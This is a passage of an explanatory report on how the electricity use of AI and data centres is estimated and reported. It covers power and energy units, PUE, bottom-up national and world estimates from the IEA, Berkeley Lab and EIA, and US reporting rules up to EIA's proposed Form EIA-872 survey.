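# How the Energy Use of AI Services Enters Public Reporting and Power Planning

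## What does "the energy use of AI" mean, and who needs to know it?

The energy use of artificial intelligence (AI) is the electricity that computers use to train AI models and run them for users, plus a share of the electricity used to cool the computers and supply them with power. Almost all of it is used in data centres, the buildings or campuses that house servers and their cooling and power equipment. These data centres also handle e-mail, payments, video streaming and company databases, so the electricity use of data centres and that of AI are different quantities, though people often confuse the two in public debate.

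Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), and some projections for 2028 reach 12%. Growth on that scale forces governments and power companies to estimate AI's energy use, but no single figure meets all their needs. A statistician wants to know how much electricity data centres used last year. A planner at a grid operator, the body that runs a region's transmission system and forecasts its demand, wants to know how much power a proposed data-centre campus will draw on a hot afternoon in 2030.

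### Power, energy and their units

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is power summed over time, measured in watt-hours. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for one hour uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour. Each larger unit is a thousand times the one before it. The examples below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Power | Energy | Example |
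|---|---|---|
| watt (W) | watt-hour (Wh) | An advanced data-centre graphics chip (GPU) of early 2025 had a maximum rating of 350 to 700 W |
| kilowatt (kW) | kilowatt-hour (kWh) | A computer with eight advanced GPUs drew about 7.9 kW while training a model, and used 62 kWh in eight hours |
| megawatt (MW) | megawatt-hour (MWh) | A "hyperscale" data centre starts at about 100 MW, enough for some 80,000 US households |
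| gigawatt (GW) | gigawatt-hour (GWh) | Training one large AI model took an estimated 50 GWh |
| terawatt (TW) | terawatt-hour (TWh) | US data centres used about 176 TWh in 2023 |

A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 MW adds up to 8.76 GWh a year, and 1 TWh a year equals a steady draw of about 114 MW.

Confusing units of power with units of energy is an easy mistake to make, and the most common one in this field. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that training one large model required 25.3 MW, and another that training a different model consumed 50 GWh. These two figures don't show which model used more electricity, because 25.3 MW is a rate and doesn't include how long the training lasted. At that rate, training would take about 82 days to use 50 GWh.

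### From the servers to the grid connection

The servers, storage and network equipment in a data centre make up its IT load. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment come on top. The usual measure of that overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy of its IT equipment

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The international standard requires both to be measured over the same period (ISO/IEC, 2016). The Green Grid, an industry consortium, promoted the metric from 2006 as a way to compare facilities (IEEE, *Power Usage Effectiveness*). A PUE of 1.0 means no overhead. A server room the size of a large closet typically has a PUE of about 2, so about half its electricity doesn't reach the computers.

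Bigger data centres have lower PUEs, but they vary. Matevosyan and Mai (2026), in *Grid Integration of Large Loads*, a report for a nonprofit group of power-system engineers, estimate that servers use roughly 45% to 75% of a data centre's power, storage and networking use about 5% each, and cooling uses 5% to 30%. Those shares imply PUEs between about 1.2 and 1.8. Applying one PUE to a whole country's data centres will therefore give the wrong figure for many of them.

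PUE also measures only the building's efficiency, not how well the computers use their electricity. Suppose a data centre's IT equipment uses 100 GWh a year and its overhead uses 20 GWh, for a PUE of 1.2. The operator then installs servers that do the same work on 60 GWh, and the overhead falls to 15 GWh. Total use drops from 120 to 75 GWh, but the PUE worsens to 1.25. Measuring the total also requires rules. According to ISO, the updated edition of the standard adds guidance on mixed-use buildings and clarifies the treatment of on-site generation. In both cases, the data centre's total energy can differ from what the utility delivers.

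We can use PUE to calculate how much power a data centre draws from the grid, given how much its IT equipment draws. Suppose a data centre has 100 MW of IT capacity, meaning that its IT equipment would draw 100 MW at full load. On average the equipment draws 70% of that, and the PUE over the year is 1.2.

- Average IT load: 100 MW × 0.70 = 70 MW
- Average draw of the whole site: 70 MW × 1.2 = 84 MW
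- Energy over a year: 84 MW × 8,760 hours = 735,840 MWh, or about 0.74 TWh
- Draw with all IT equipment at full power: 100 MW × 1.2 = 120 MW

The grid may have to supply more than 120 MW, since 1.2 is a yearly average and cooling uses the most power in hot weather. If the ratio rises to 1.3 on the hottest afternoon, the peak is 130 MW.

The site draws 84 MW on average and 120 MW at its peak, a ratio of 70% that engineers call the load factor. A planner who divided the annual energy by 8,760 hours would provide for only 84 MW and leave the site at least 36 MW short. A journalist who multiplied the peak by 8,760 hours would report 1.05 TWh, 43% too much. If the "100 MW" in the press release referred to the grid connection instead of the IT equipment, the same assumptions would give 0.61 TWh.

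"Capacity" has several meanings too. Installed capacity is the power that the equipment on site could draw. A 2026 conference paper from ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation, defines it as a sum of potential demand. Contracted capacity is the power the utility has agreed to supply, and drawn capacity is the power the site takes from the grid at a given moment. The developer of the example site might contract for 200 MW to leave room for a second building, install 120 MW of equipment, and draw 40 MW in the first year while the servers arrive. Any of these figures can be published as the size of the data centre.

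The gaps between them can be large and can last for years. In August 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had 17 large loads (customers big enough to need their own grid study) due to come online later that year. Utility Dive reported that their combined peak demand would be about 6.6 GW, but that they would take about five years to reach it. Requested capacity is an even less reliable guide to future demand, because an interconnection request is only an application to connect, and many never become projects. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, recommend that forecasters consider separately whether a project gets built, when it starts, what share of its requested peak it ever needs, how fast it ramps up, and how its power use varies from hour to hour.

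### Training, inference and the other work

Training produces a model by having thousands of chips work through a large body of data, often for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the service, and its energy use grows with the number and length of the requests. An estimate of training energy is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a popular service uses over its life. The energy of a single request is a separate quantity with its own measurement problems.

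Training and inference also load the grid differently. During training, the chips run close to their limit for long stretches; in the eight-GPU test in the table above, they averaged 93% utilisation. But they tend to compute at the same time and then pause at the same time to exchange results, and Matevosyan and Mai warn that these cycles can swing a site's demand by tens of megawatts within seconds. Inference has to respond while a user waits, so its demand tends to follow users' daily activity, and operators have less freedom to postpone work or put the servers far away.

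AI of both kinds still accounts for less than half of data-centre energy use. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, estimated in 2024 that AI consumed 10% to 20% of data-centre energy. ENGIE Resources (2026) reports a more recent EPRI estimate of 15% to 25%. If that range is right, attributing all data-centre electricity to AI overstates AI's use by a factor of four to nearly seven. The share also depends on what counts as AI. For example, a search engine that ranks its results with a neural network could be included or excluded. AI accounts for much of the current growth in data-centre construction, so a planner who looked only at today's share would underestimate its future energy use.

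### What a utility's meter records

A utility measures electricity where its line enters the customer's site. The meter records how much electricity the site uses and when, which is enough for billing. The reading doesn't show how much of that electricity was used to train a language model and how much was used to store photographs.

To estimate a model's energy use from a building's meter reading, someone has to subtract the cooling and losses, divide the remainder among the companies in the building, work out which machines each company used for AI, and then assign those machines' hours to particular models. Different parties hold the information for each step. In a multi-tenant data centre, which rents space to many customers, the owner is responsible for the grid connection but does not control the tenants' computing. A large campus may devote one part to cloud services, another to AI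 training and a third to storage. A popular model may run in dozens of buildings on several grids, so no single meter records all of its energy use.

Many developers also plan to generate some of their own electricity, which does not appear in the utility's sales if it never passes through the utility's meter. The companies could supply much of the missing information from their own records, but Matevosyan and Mai report that developers often treat demand profiles and ramping behaviour as proprietary.

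### Who uses the numbers

| User | Question | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical agencies | How much did data centres use? | Past annual energy, with the same measurement boundary every year |
| Utilities and grid operators | What must the system supply, where and when? | Future peak demand by place and hour, and how each site behaves during faults |
| Regulators | Who pays for the new lines and plants? | Contracted and drawn capacity for each project, and the costs it causes |
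| Legislators | Does the law need to change? | Comparable totals and trends, and the effect on bills |
| The public | What will this do to bills and to the local area? | Local figures with a plain statement of what they include |

The measurement boundary in the first row specifies which equipment, idle time and overhead a figure includes. Without one, two agencies can publish different but correct totals for the same buildings.

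Grid operators need the most detailed data. Matevosyan and Mai want forecasts with sub-hourly and seasonal detail, transmission plans that are specific to each substation, and connection studies that capture changes from one millisecond to the next. This detail is lost in annual averages. On 22 July 2026 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 3,800 MW of data-centre load to drop off the grid, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. If that load had stayed off for a full hour, consumption would have fallen by 0.0038 TWh, too little to notice in a national total. But the control room faced a sudden surplus of generation and large swings in voltage and frequency.

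A simplification that suits one user can mislead another. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in its 2026 long-term outlook, assumed that data-centre servers draw essentially the same power at every hour of the day. This assumption introduces little error into an estimate of annual energy, but an engineer who has to keep the voltage steady next to a training campus could not use it.

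Regulators are involved because someone has to pay for what the planners build. Wilson and Meyer point out that if a forecast is too low, the region may run short of power, and if it is too high, customers can end up paying for plants and lines that nobody needs. A high load factor can help, because a site that uses its connection around the clock spreads the fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. The consultancy E3 (2026) argues that data centres can hold rates down this way if the utility's tariff protects other customers from the risks. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the US Department of Energy told federal regulators in October 2026 that continuously tracking whether projects start, shrink, are delayed or are dropped would help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible. Patel (2026), in *White House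 Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, reports that Congress and the White House had taken up the same concern by July.

### Two streams of numbers and the bodies behind them

These needs have produced two largely separate sets of figures. For public reporting, operators or utilities state how much electricity data centres used in a past year, and an agency publishes totals, usually in terawatt-hours and usually without naming individual sites. For planning, developers tell utilities how much power they expect to need, mostly for buildings that do not yet exist, and grid operators turn those requests into a forecast of peak demand in megawatts at particular places. Forecasters ought to connect the two by checking old predictions against measured use, but Wilson and Meyer found that utilities have little historical data on these customers and rarely share what they have.

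In the United States, EIA, the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, is mainly responsible for public reporting. Its ten electric power surveys cover the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). Data centres buy electricity, so they mostly fall outside those surveys. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA proposed an annual survey of every data centre with at least 1 MW of IT capacity on 27 November 2026, saying that no source comprehensively measures their energy use.

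Planning in the United States involves many more organisations. Utilities receive connection requests, and regional grid operators such as PJM and ERCOT forecast demand and run the wholesale markets. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and most of those markets. In 2026 it ordered the regional operators it regulates to address problems in their rules for connecting large loads, including costs that shift onto other customers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, and FERC has directed it to finish a first set for large computing loads by 31 December 2026. State utility commissions set the retail rates that households pay and, in many states, approve utilities' investment plans. PJM can therefore include a data centre in its forecast while NERC treats it as a reliability risk and a state commission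 considers it in a rate case, each using a different megawatt figure.

The European Union divides the work similarly but has a more direct channel for reporting. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data-centre operators report through national schemes or directly to a European Commission database. Eurostat and the national statistical offices compile general energy statistics. Planning starts with national grid operators, such as EirGrid in Ireland, overseen by national regulators. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, combines their forecasts into continent-wide plans, which ACER, the EU agency for cooperation among energy regulators, reviews. Britain, outside the EU, has its own system operator, NESO, and regulator, Ofgem.

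## How are national and world totals estimated without meter readings?

Researchers count the machines in data centres and multiply by the electricity each one probably uses, because no agency adds up the meter readings of every data centre in the United States or the world. They call this method bottom-up estimation. The most widely used official figures are produced this way. The world figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, and the US figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Energy.

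### The bottom-up calculation

In its simplest form the calculation is one line:

energy per year = machines in use × power per machine × utilisation × PUE × 8,760 hours

1. Count the machines in use. Take last year's stock, add this year's shipments and subtract the machines that owners retire.
2. Multiply by the power one machine draws at full load. For an AI chip this has to include its share of the server around it, with its processors, memory and fans. The eight-GPU computer in the previous section drew about 7.9 kW, or nearly 1 kW per GPU, although the chips themselves had ratings of 700 W at most.
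3. Multiply by utilisation, here the fraction of full power that the machines draw on average over the year.
4. Multiply by PUE to add cooling and electrical losses.
5. Multiply by the hours in a year.

Take one million accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, at 1.2 kW each including their share of the server:

- Full IT load: 1,000,000 × 1.2 kW = 1,200 MW
- Average IT load at 60% utilisation: 720 MW
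- Average draw with a PUE of 1.2: 864 MW
- Energy over a year: 864 MW × 8,760 hours = about 7.6 TWh

At 80% utilisation, the same chips use about 10.1 TWh, which raises the estimate by a third. Only the operators know the actual utilisation rate.

"Utilisation" can also mean the share of its computing capacity that a server uses, and the two percentages differ because an idle server still draws power. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Berkeley Lab's latest national estimate, therefore calculate average power in two parts:

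average power = power when busy × share of time busy + idle power × share of time idle

They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If the servers in the example compute at full power 60% of the time and idle for the rest, they average 68% of full power, and the total is 8.6 TWh instead of 7.6 TWh. For training, they assume that servers are busy 80% of the time, which would give 10.6 TWh. For inference, they assume only 20% by 2030, which would give about 4.5 TWh. Energy estimates based only on a count of chips can therefore differ by more than a factor of two.

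### How good the inputs are

Smith and colleagues tested how far their estimate for 2030, 649 TWh, moves when one assumption changes.

| Input | Main assumption | Alternative | Change in 2030 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips shipped to the US | A market researcher's forecast | 15% fewer | −11% |
| Custom AI chips shipped | The same forecast | 15% more | +2% |
| Average life of an AI server | 5 years | 4 years | −9% |
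| Inference servers | Busy 20% of the time, idling at 20% of rated power | 30% and 30% | +21% |

The last row matters most and has the weakest evidence. The laboratory's 2024 report assumed 40% utilisation for inference. Several industry experts later told the researchers this was too high, because operators buy enough servers for the busiest hour and many are idle the rest of the day. The researchers lowered the figure but had no measurements to confirm the new one. For idle power, a measurement from Brookhaven National Laboratory supports 20%. Some experts suspected that idle power at commercial sites is as high as 50%, since operators may keep servers in a more active state to answer users quickly. A hardware architect at a chip company supported the lower figure but did not confirm that it holds once customers have installed the machines.

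Shipment figures are less certain than they look. Smith and colleagues buy theirs from IDC, a market-research firm, whose analysts estimate shipments partly by dividing sales revenue by a modelled average price. Recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, while forecast revenue has risen, as the industry moves to fewer, larger and more power-hungry chips. Multiplying the chip count from an earlier forecast by the wattage of a new chip therefore gives a total that is far too high.

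Custom chips, such as the ones Google designs for itself, are even harder to count because their makers report revenue in aggregate and their owners rarely disclose deployments. IDC uses the worldwide total as its US figure. Some of these chips are certainly outside the US, since Google sells computing time on them in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong, but the researchers found no data on how many.

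The estimate also depends on which PUE is used. The laboratory's simulations give a PUE of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024, compared with a national average of 1.45 for all data centres. Applying the national average to AI servers would overstate their electricity use by about 27%.

### Other routes to a total

Utility sales are measured, but their categories are too broad to isolate data centres. *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reports that EIA expects the US commercial sector to buy 3.3% more electricity in 2026 and a further 2.7% the year after, which would be most of the increase in national consumption. That sector also includes offices, shops, schools and hospitals, where falling use can hide growth in data centres. Sales also leave out electricity generated on site. EIA's proposed survey of data centres would directly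 address the problem of broad categories.

Company reports are based on electricity bills and are probably the most accurate figures for the companies that publish them. They usually give one worldwide, company-wide total, without separating AI from other computing. Adding these totals together can also introduce errors, because when a company rents space in another firm's building, both may count the same electricity, or neither may. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of its April 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA asks technology companies for more systematic disclosure to make its own outlook more robust.

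A third approach is to list the buildings. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”*, reports that the IEA now tracks construction at 93 large AI sites by satellite, and that fewer than 100 such projects would together need 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand. This is a good way to find out what developers are actually building, but it gives capacity, which analysts must still convert into energy. Running at full power around the clock, 50 GW comes to 438 TWh a year. According to Smith and colleagues, US data centres use about half the capacity of their grid connections on average, which would reduce the total to 219 TWh. Satellite images don't show how many servers are inside or how busy they are, and a list of large sites omits the server rooms in ordinary office buildings.

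Analysts can also start from how many processors, and how much of the memory that goes with them, factories produce. Because a small number of suppliers make every AI chip, their output limits how fast AI's electricity use can grow in the next year or two. Production figures don't show which country the chips end up in or how long they wait for a building with power, and they leave out conventional servers. Chip supply is the first term of the bottom-up calculation, and analysts still need other sources for the remaining terms.

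### The world total

IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected 945 TWh for 2030. The key input was the industry's near-term forecast of server shipments, adjusted for limits on supply. A year later, IEA estimated 485 TWh for 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres' share had risen to about 1.7%.

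The near-identical figures for 2030 are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the second estimate appears to extend the first. The IEA reports growth of 17% in 2025, and 415 TWh plus 17% is 485 TWh. w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) notes that total electricity demand grew by 3% in the same year. Investment and project pipelines had surged, but shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment had made the faster scenarios less likely before 2030. These changes roughly offset each other, so the IEA kept its projection for 2030.

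The IEA published a newer outlook in November 2026. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a short news item, gives the outlook's 2030 figure as 1,000 TWh, which could be a small upward revision from 950 TWh or just the same figure rounded.

The range for 2035 is much wider. In its 2025 report, the IEA projected about 700 TWh if AI adoption disappoints and local bottlenecks persist, about 970 TWh if hardware and software efficiency improves faster than expected, and more than 1,700 TWh if adoption accelerates and supply keeps up. Its central case is roughly 1,200 TWh. The IEA doesn't assign probabilities to these scenarios, so the central case isn't necessarily the most likely.

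### The US total

The United States has an older series of estimates, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, published in December 2024, updates its 2016 study, as Congress required in the Energy Act of 2020. The report reconstructs consumption since 2014 from earlier studies and historical shipments, and it is the source of the 176 TWh for 2023 in the previous section. Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028* gives the report's range for 2028 as 325 to 580 TWh. The 12% share that still circulates in public debate comes from the top of that range. The laboratory calculated that upper figure by setting every uncertain input to its highest value at once, and it published no central estimate.

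The June 2026 successor does have one. Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024 and project 649 TWh for 2030. The 2030 figure could be as low as 521 TWh or as high as 843 TWh if all the uncertain inputs err in the same direction. The table compares their figures with the earlier ones and with IEA's for the United States. The 2023 figure in the last column is calculated from the 14% growth they report for 2024, and IEA's 2024 figure is calculated from its projected increase of 240 TWh, or 130%, by 2030.

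| US data centres, TWh | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, December 2024 | IEA, April 2025 | Smith and colleagues, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | – | about 168 |
| 2024 | – | about 185 | 192 |
| 2028 | 325–580 | – | 464 |
| 2030 | – | about 430 | 649 (521–843) |

The estimates for past years are within about 5% of each other. This agreement is some evidence that they are accurate, but all three depend on shipment data and similar assumptions about how servers run, so a mistake in those would affect them all. The laboratory has also lowered its figures for earlier years, mainly because its suppliers revised the number of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and because it now assumes that inference servers use less power.

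The laboratory's 2030 figure for the United States, 649 TWh, is about 50% above IEA's. Smith and colleagues describe IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own and attribute the difference to shipment forecasts, which IEA took from early 2025 and they took from the end of that year. This probably explains most of the gap, but not all of it, because IEA has since updated its world projection and barely changed it. On IEA's 2025 figures, the rest of the world would use about 520 TWh in 2030. Adding the laboratory's US figure gives nearly 1,170 TWh, over a fifth more than the 950 TWh that IEA still expected in April 2026. Unless data centres elsewhere grow much less than IEA thought, either the laboratory's US figure is too high or IEA's world figure is too low.

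The two models include different things, which may explain some of this. IEA allows for bottlenecks in its central case, while the laboratory does not model changes in supply chains, regulation or the availability of grid power. The laboratory's 649 TWh is best read as what the forecast equipment would consume if all of it were installed in buildings with electricity. If power runs short, some of those chips will stay in storage or go abroad.

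Estimates are also safer to compare in terawatt-hours than as percentages, because a percentage depends on the forecast of total consumption. Smith and colleagues equate 649 TWh with 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, using a NERC forecast that implies a national total of about 5,500 TWh. Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027* reports an EIA forecast of 4,399 TWh for 2027. Total consumption would have to grow by nearly 8% a year after that to reach 5,500 TWh in 2030. If it grew by 3% a year, the same data centres would account for 13.5% of the total.

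Converting total consumption into grid capacity requires another assumption. Smith and colleagues estimate 148 GW of grid connections in 2030 by assuming that sites use half of their connection capacity on average. In their scenario with busier inference servers, consumption rises to 782 TWh but grid capacity does not increase, because the same equipment is used more.

### EIA's long-term outlook

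EIA's figures, which often appear next to these, are at most partly independent of them. *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that EIA takes the number of servers and their power draw from the laboratory's 2024 report, then uses its own 2018 survey of commercial buildings to distribute the servers among regions and building types. An error in the laboratory's server count would therefore carry over into EIA's projection.

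The estimates also differ in scope, because EIA's headline figure covers only servers. EIA models cooling separately, assuming that data-centre floorspace needed almost three times as much cooling as other commercial floorspace in 2018. OK Energy Today reports that servers used 7% of commercial-sector electricity in 2025. That sector uses a little over a third of the country's electricity, so 7% is roughly 100 TWh. The laboratory's growth rates imply about 234 TWh for all data-centre equipment in the same year, but more than a third of that goes to cooling, power losses and networking. Without those, its figure is around 150 TWh. The remaining gap may arise because EIA starts from a building survey that predates the AI boom.

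In EIA's scenarios, servers use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050. Most of that range comes from two assumptions. In the lower case, the American Public Power Association reports, the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040. EIA also assumes in this case that servers' power draw falls by an extra 10% every three years after 2040. In the higher case, according to Utility Dive, exponential growth continues to 2050 and efficiency improves only at its historical rate. Nobody has evidence about server purchases in the 2040s, and EIA describes its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) as an analysis of alternative futures, "not a set of predictions".

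### How much of the total is AI

Each of these models estimates AI's energy use from a stand-in, usually the type of chip or the type of building, rather than measuring it directly. The estimate depends on which stand-in the model uses.

The IEA's 2025 chapter divides servers into accelerated ones, whose growth comes mainly from AI, and conventional ones. It projects that electricity use by accelerated servers will grow 30% a year and account for almost half of the 530 TWh total increase from 2024 to 2030. These projections imply that accelerated servers used about 62 to 69 TWh in 2024, since almost half of the increase is about 240 to 265 TWh and six years of 30% growth multiplies consumption by 4.8. That is 15% to 17% of all data-centre electricity in 2024, rising to about a third in 2030. These shares exclude cooling for the servers, which would add a few percentage points.

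The result for 2024 fits the Electric Power Research Institute's estimates of 10% to 25% in the previous section. Smith and colleagues estimate a much higher share for the United States in 2030.

| Estimate | What counts as AI | Share of data-centre electricity |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2024, from IEA's growth rates | Accelerated servers, without cooling | 15–17% |
| World, 2030, from IEA's growth rates | Accelerated servers, without cooling | About a third |
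| US, 2030, Smith and colleagues | AI servers, without cooling | 55% (53–59% in the cases reported) |
| US, 2030, the same with a PUE of 1.136 | AI servers and their overhead | About 62% |

Some of the difference between a third and 55% is real, since the United States has a large part of the world's AI capacity, and some comes from the newer shipment forecasts. The definitions also differ, because the laboratory includes AI servers without accelerators, which it estimates as a fixed ratio to the accelerated ones.

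IEA's other measure is the electricity use of AI-focused data centres. NS Energy's *energy and ai key findings from the iea* reports that the agency's 2025 projection had this use more than quadrupling by 2030. In its 2026 update, IEA reports that it rose 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple from there by 2030. That would bring it to 4.5 times the 2024 level, which agrees with the earlier projection. The summary doesn't give the figures in terawatt-hours, but the growth rate can be used to estimate an upper limit. All data centres together used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, so if use at AI-focused sites grew by half and use at other sites didn't fall, the AI-focused sites used at most 140 TWh in 2024, a third of the total.

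Neither stand-in is exact, because accelerators also run weather models and render film effects, ordinary processors handle many smaller AI tasks, and a building designed for AI may host other work. Even so, AI clearly accounts for a far larger share of the growth than of the existing stock. According to 金融界, the IEA expects about three-quarters of the coming growth to go to data centres for AI training and inference. The evidence supports only a rough range for AI's share today, between a tenth and a third.

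The split of AI servers' power between training and inference is even less certain. Smith and colleagues use figures from Omdia, another market-research firm, to assign about 35% of that power to training in 2024 and 20% in 2030. The split affects their estimate of total electricity use because they assume that training servers are busy four times as much of the time as inference servers. If training still had a 35% share in 2030, their formula would give roughly 15% higher electricity use for the same number of AI servers.

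## What must data centres in the United States report?

In early December 2026, no federal rule required privately owned data centres to tell a statistical agency how much electricity they use. On 27 November, EIA proposed an annual survey of data centres, and on 3 December President Trump signed a law under which utilities will report their sales to data centres separately. Neither has produced figures yet. A few states have disclosure laws that cover data centres, but none of those described below makes a site's annual electricity use public.

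### The gap in federal statistics

Congress set up the present energy statistics system in the 1970s, when the main worry was supply. In 1976 it created the office that became EIA, as the advocacy group ARI recounts in *Information is Power* (2026). EIA's surveys still reflect that history. Power plants and utilities report to EIA in detail. EIA has also surveyed manufacturers since the 1980s, lately every four years. *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, its notice of February 2026, proposes to survey them every year. EIA has occasionally surveyed a sample of commercial buildings, but the sample includes few data centres because most of the buildings are places such as offices, shops and schools.

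A data centre with its own grid-connected power plant of 1 MW or more must report that plant to EIA on Form EIA-860, as other plant operators do. This gives EIA some data on generators at data centres, but not on how much electricity the servers and cooling use.

EIA has tried to fill the gap before. The Congressional Research Service describes a pilot, reported in 2021, in which EIA approached 50 data centres and nine responded. In early 2024 EIA tried to make cryptocurrency miners, whose sites also hold many computers that use a lot of electricity, answer a survey. It used an emergency procedure to start the survey without the usual public comment beforehand. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey. EIA then dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

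EIA has moved in stages since then, probably in part because a voluntary survey may yield as little as the pilot did, and rushing a mandatory one risks another lawsuit.

### The pilots of 2026

On 25 March 2026, the EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies operating data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It used web questionnaires in the two states and in-person interviews in the Northern Virginia and DC area. Companies that took part had to report on at least one of their data centres in the region, but not all of them.

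On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to EIA asking for a mandatory annual survey. In the letter, which Warren's office published, they argued that the survey needed no new law because the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets EIA require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

Tristan Abbey, EIA's administrator, replied on 9 April. In the letter, EIA (2026) called the pilots a necessary step towards a nationwide mandatory survey and gave more detail on what they covered:

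- annual electricity consumption and on-site generation
- the type of data centre, its floor area and its year of construction
- PUE, server metrics and cooling systems

No company had to answer all of these questions, because EIA gave each site only some of them, based on its location. The results can't simply be added up into a regional total, and Abbey wrote that they would not be official statistics. Their main use is to show which questions companies can answer accurately. For example, the owner of a multi-tenant building may not know what servers its customers have installed.

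EIA asked for responses to the first three pilots by May. It planned a second group of pilots in at least three more states, with a refined questionnaire, and expected to finish both groups by 30 September. In late November, Voltgrid News found no published results from the 2026 pilots. Without those results, outsiders can't tell how many companies answered or whether the second group went ahead as planned. At the earlier pilot's response rate, about 35 of the 196 companies would have taken part.

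Abbey replied that EIA "currently" planned to develop a mandatory survey after evaluating the pilots. That plan doesn't oblige any company to report, so Senator Warren's office overstated the reply in the headline of its announcement, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026).

### Form EIA-872

The proposal of 27 November is the next step. EIA calls it the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, and the questionnaire would be Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News gives these terms from EIA's notice in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal:

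| Term | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Data centres with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW |
| Expected respondents | 1,400, each filing once a year |
| Total burden | 12,200 hours, or $1,158,268 at $94.94 an hour |
| First survey | 2027, covering the previous year |
| Publication | Aggregate statistics only |
| Comments close | 26 January 2027 |

The reporting burden is 8.7 hours and about $830 per respondent. A data centre with 1 MW of IT capacity, running at 70% of that capacity with a PUE of 1.5, uses about 9.2 GWh a year, which costs about $920,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even for one of the smallest sites on the list, filling in the form would cost less than a thousandth of the annual electricity bill. EIA presumably intends to ask for more than annual electricity use, because reading that total off a bill doesn't take a working day.

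The threshold applies to design capacity, the IT load the building is meant to support, not the power it draws today. A new building designed for 50 MW would have to report even if it held only 2 MW of servers. A yearly survey would help planners by showing how fast new sites fill up. The threshold is far below the 50 MW at which large-load registries kept for grid planning tend to start.

Whether a data centre must report depends on how EIA defines a facility as well as on the threshold. EIA's April letter covered dedicated buildings and "delineated portions" of buildings that primarily house servers, together with their power, cooling and network systems. A bank's server hall on two floors of its headquarters would qualify if it was large enough. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the November definition is similar and also includes campuses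 whose buildings share power and cooling. If EIA treats such a campus as one facility, three 0.6 MW buildings would together pass the threshold, although none would alone.

Leaving out sites below 1 MW should matter less than missing a few large ones. The example campus from the first section, with 100 MW of IT capacity, uses about 736 GWh a year, as much as 80 of the 1 MW sites above. If a few of the largest operators declined to answer, EIA would have to model their use, and the national total would again depend heavily on assumptions.

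### Would companies have to answer?

Data centres will probably have to answer EIA's survey, but EIA has not settled this publicly. Voltgrid News reports that the November notice contains no statement on whether answering would be mandatory. Abbey told the senators that a mandatory survey was the goal, and the 1974 law appears to give EIA the power to require answers. A voluntary survey would risk repeating the result of the earlier pilot. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal questionnaires, EIA will have to tell respondents on the final form whether they must reply.

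The same law sets the timetable. After the first comment period, EIA can revise the form and send it to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for approval, and must then invite comments again. For its manufacturing survey, EIA published the first notice in February 2026 and opened the second round of comments on 5 May, about three months later. At that pace, the second round for data centres would open around the end of February 2027, and OMB could approve the form in the spring. EIA would then collect data for 2026 during 2027, and the first national total might appear late that year at the earliest.

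### Would the survey measure AI?

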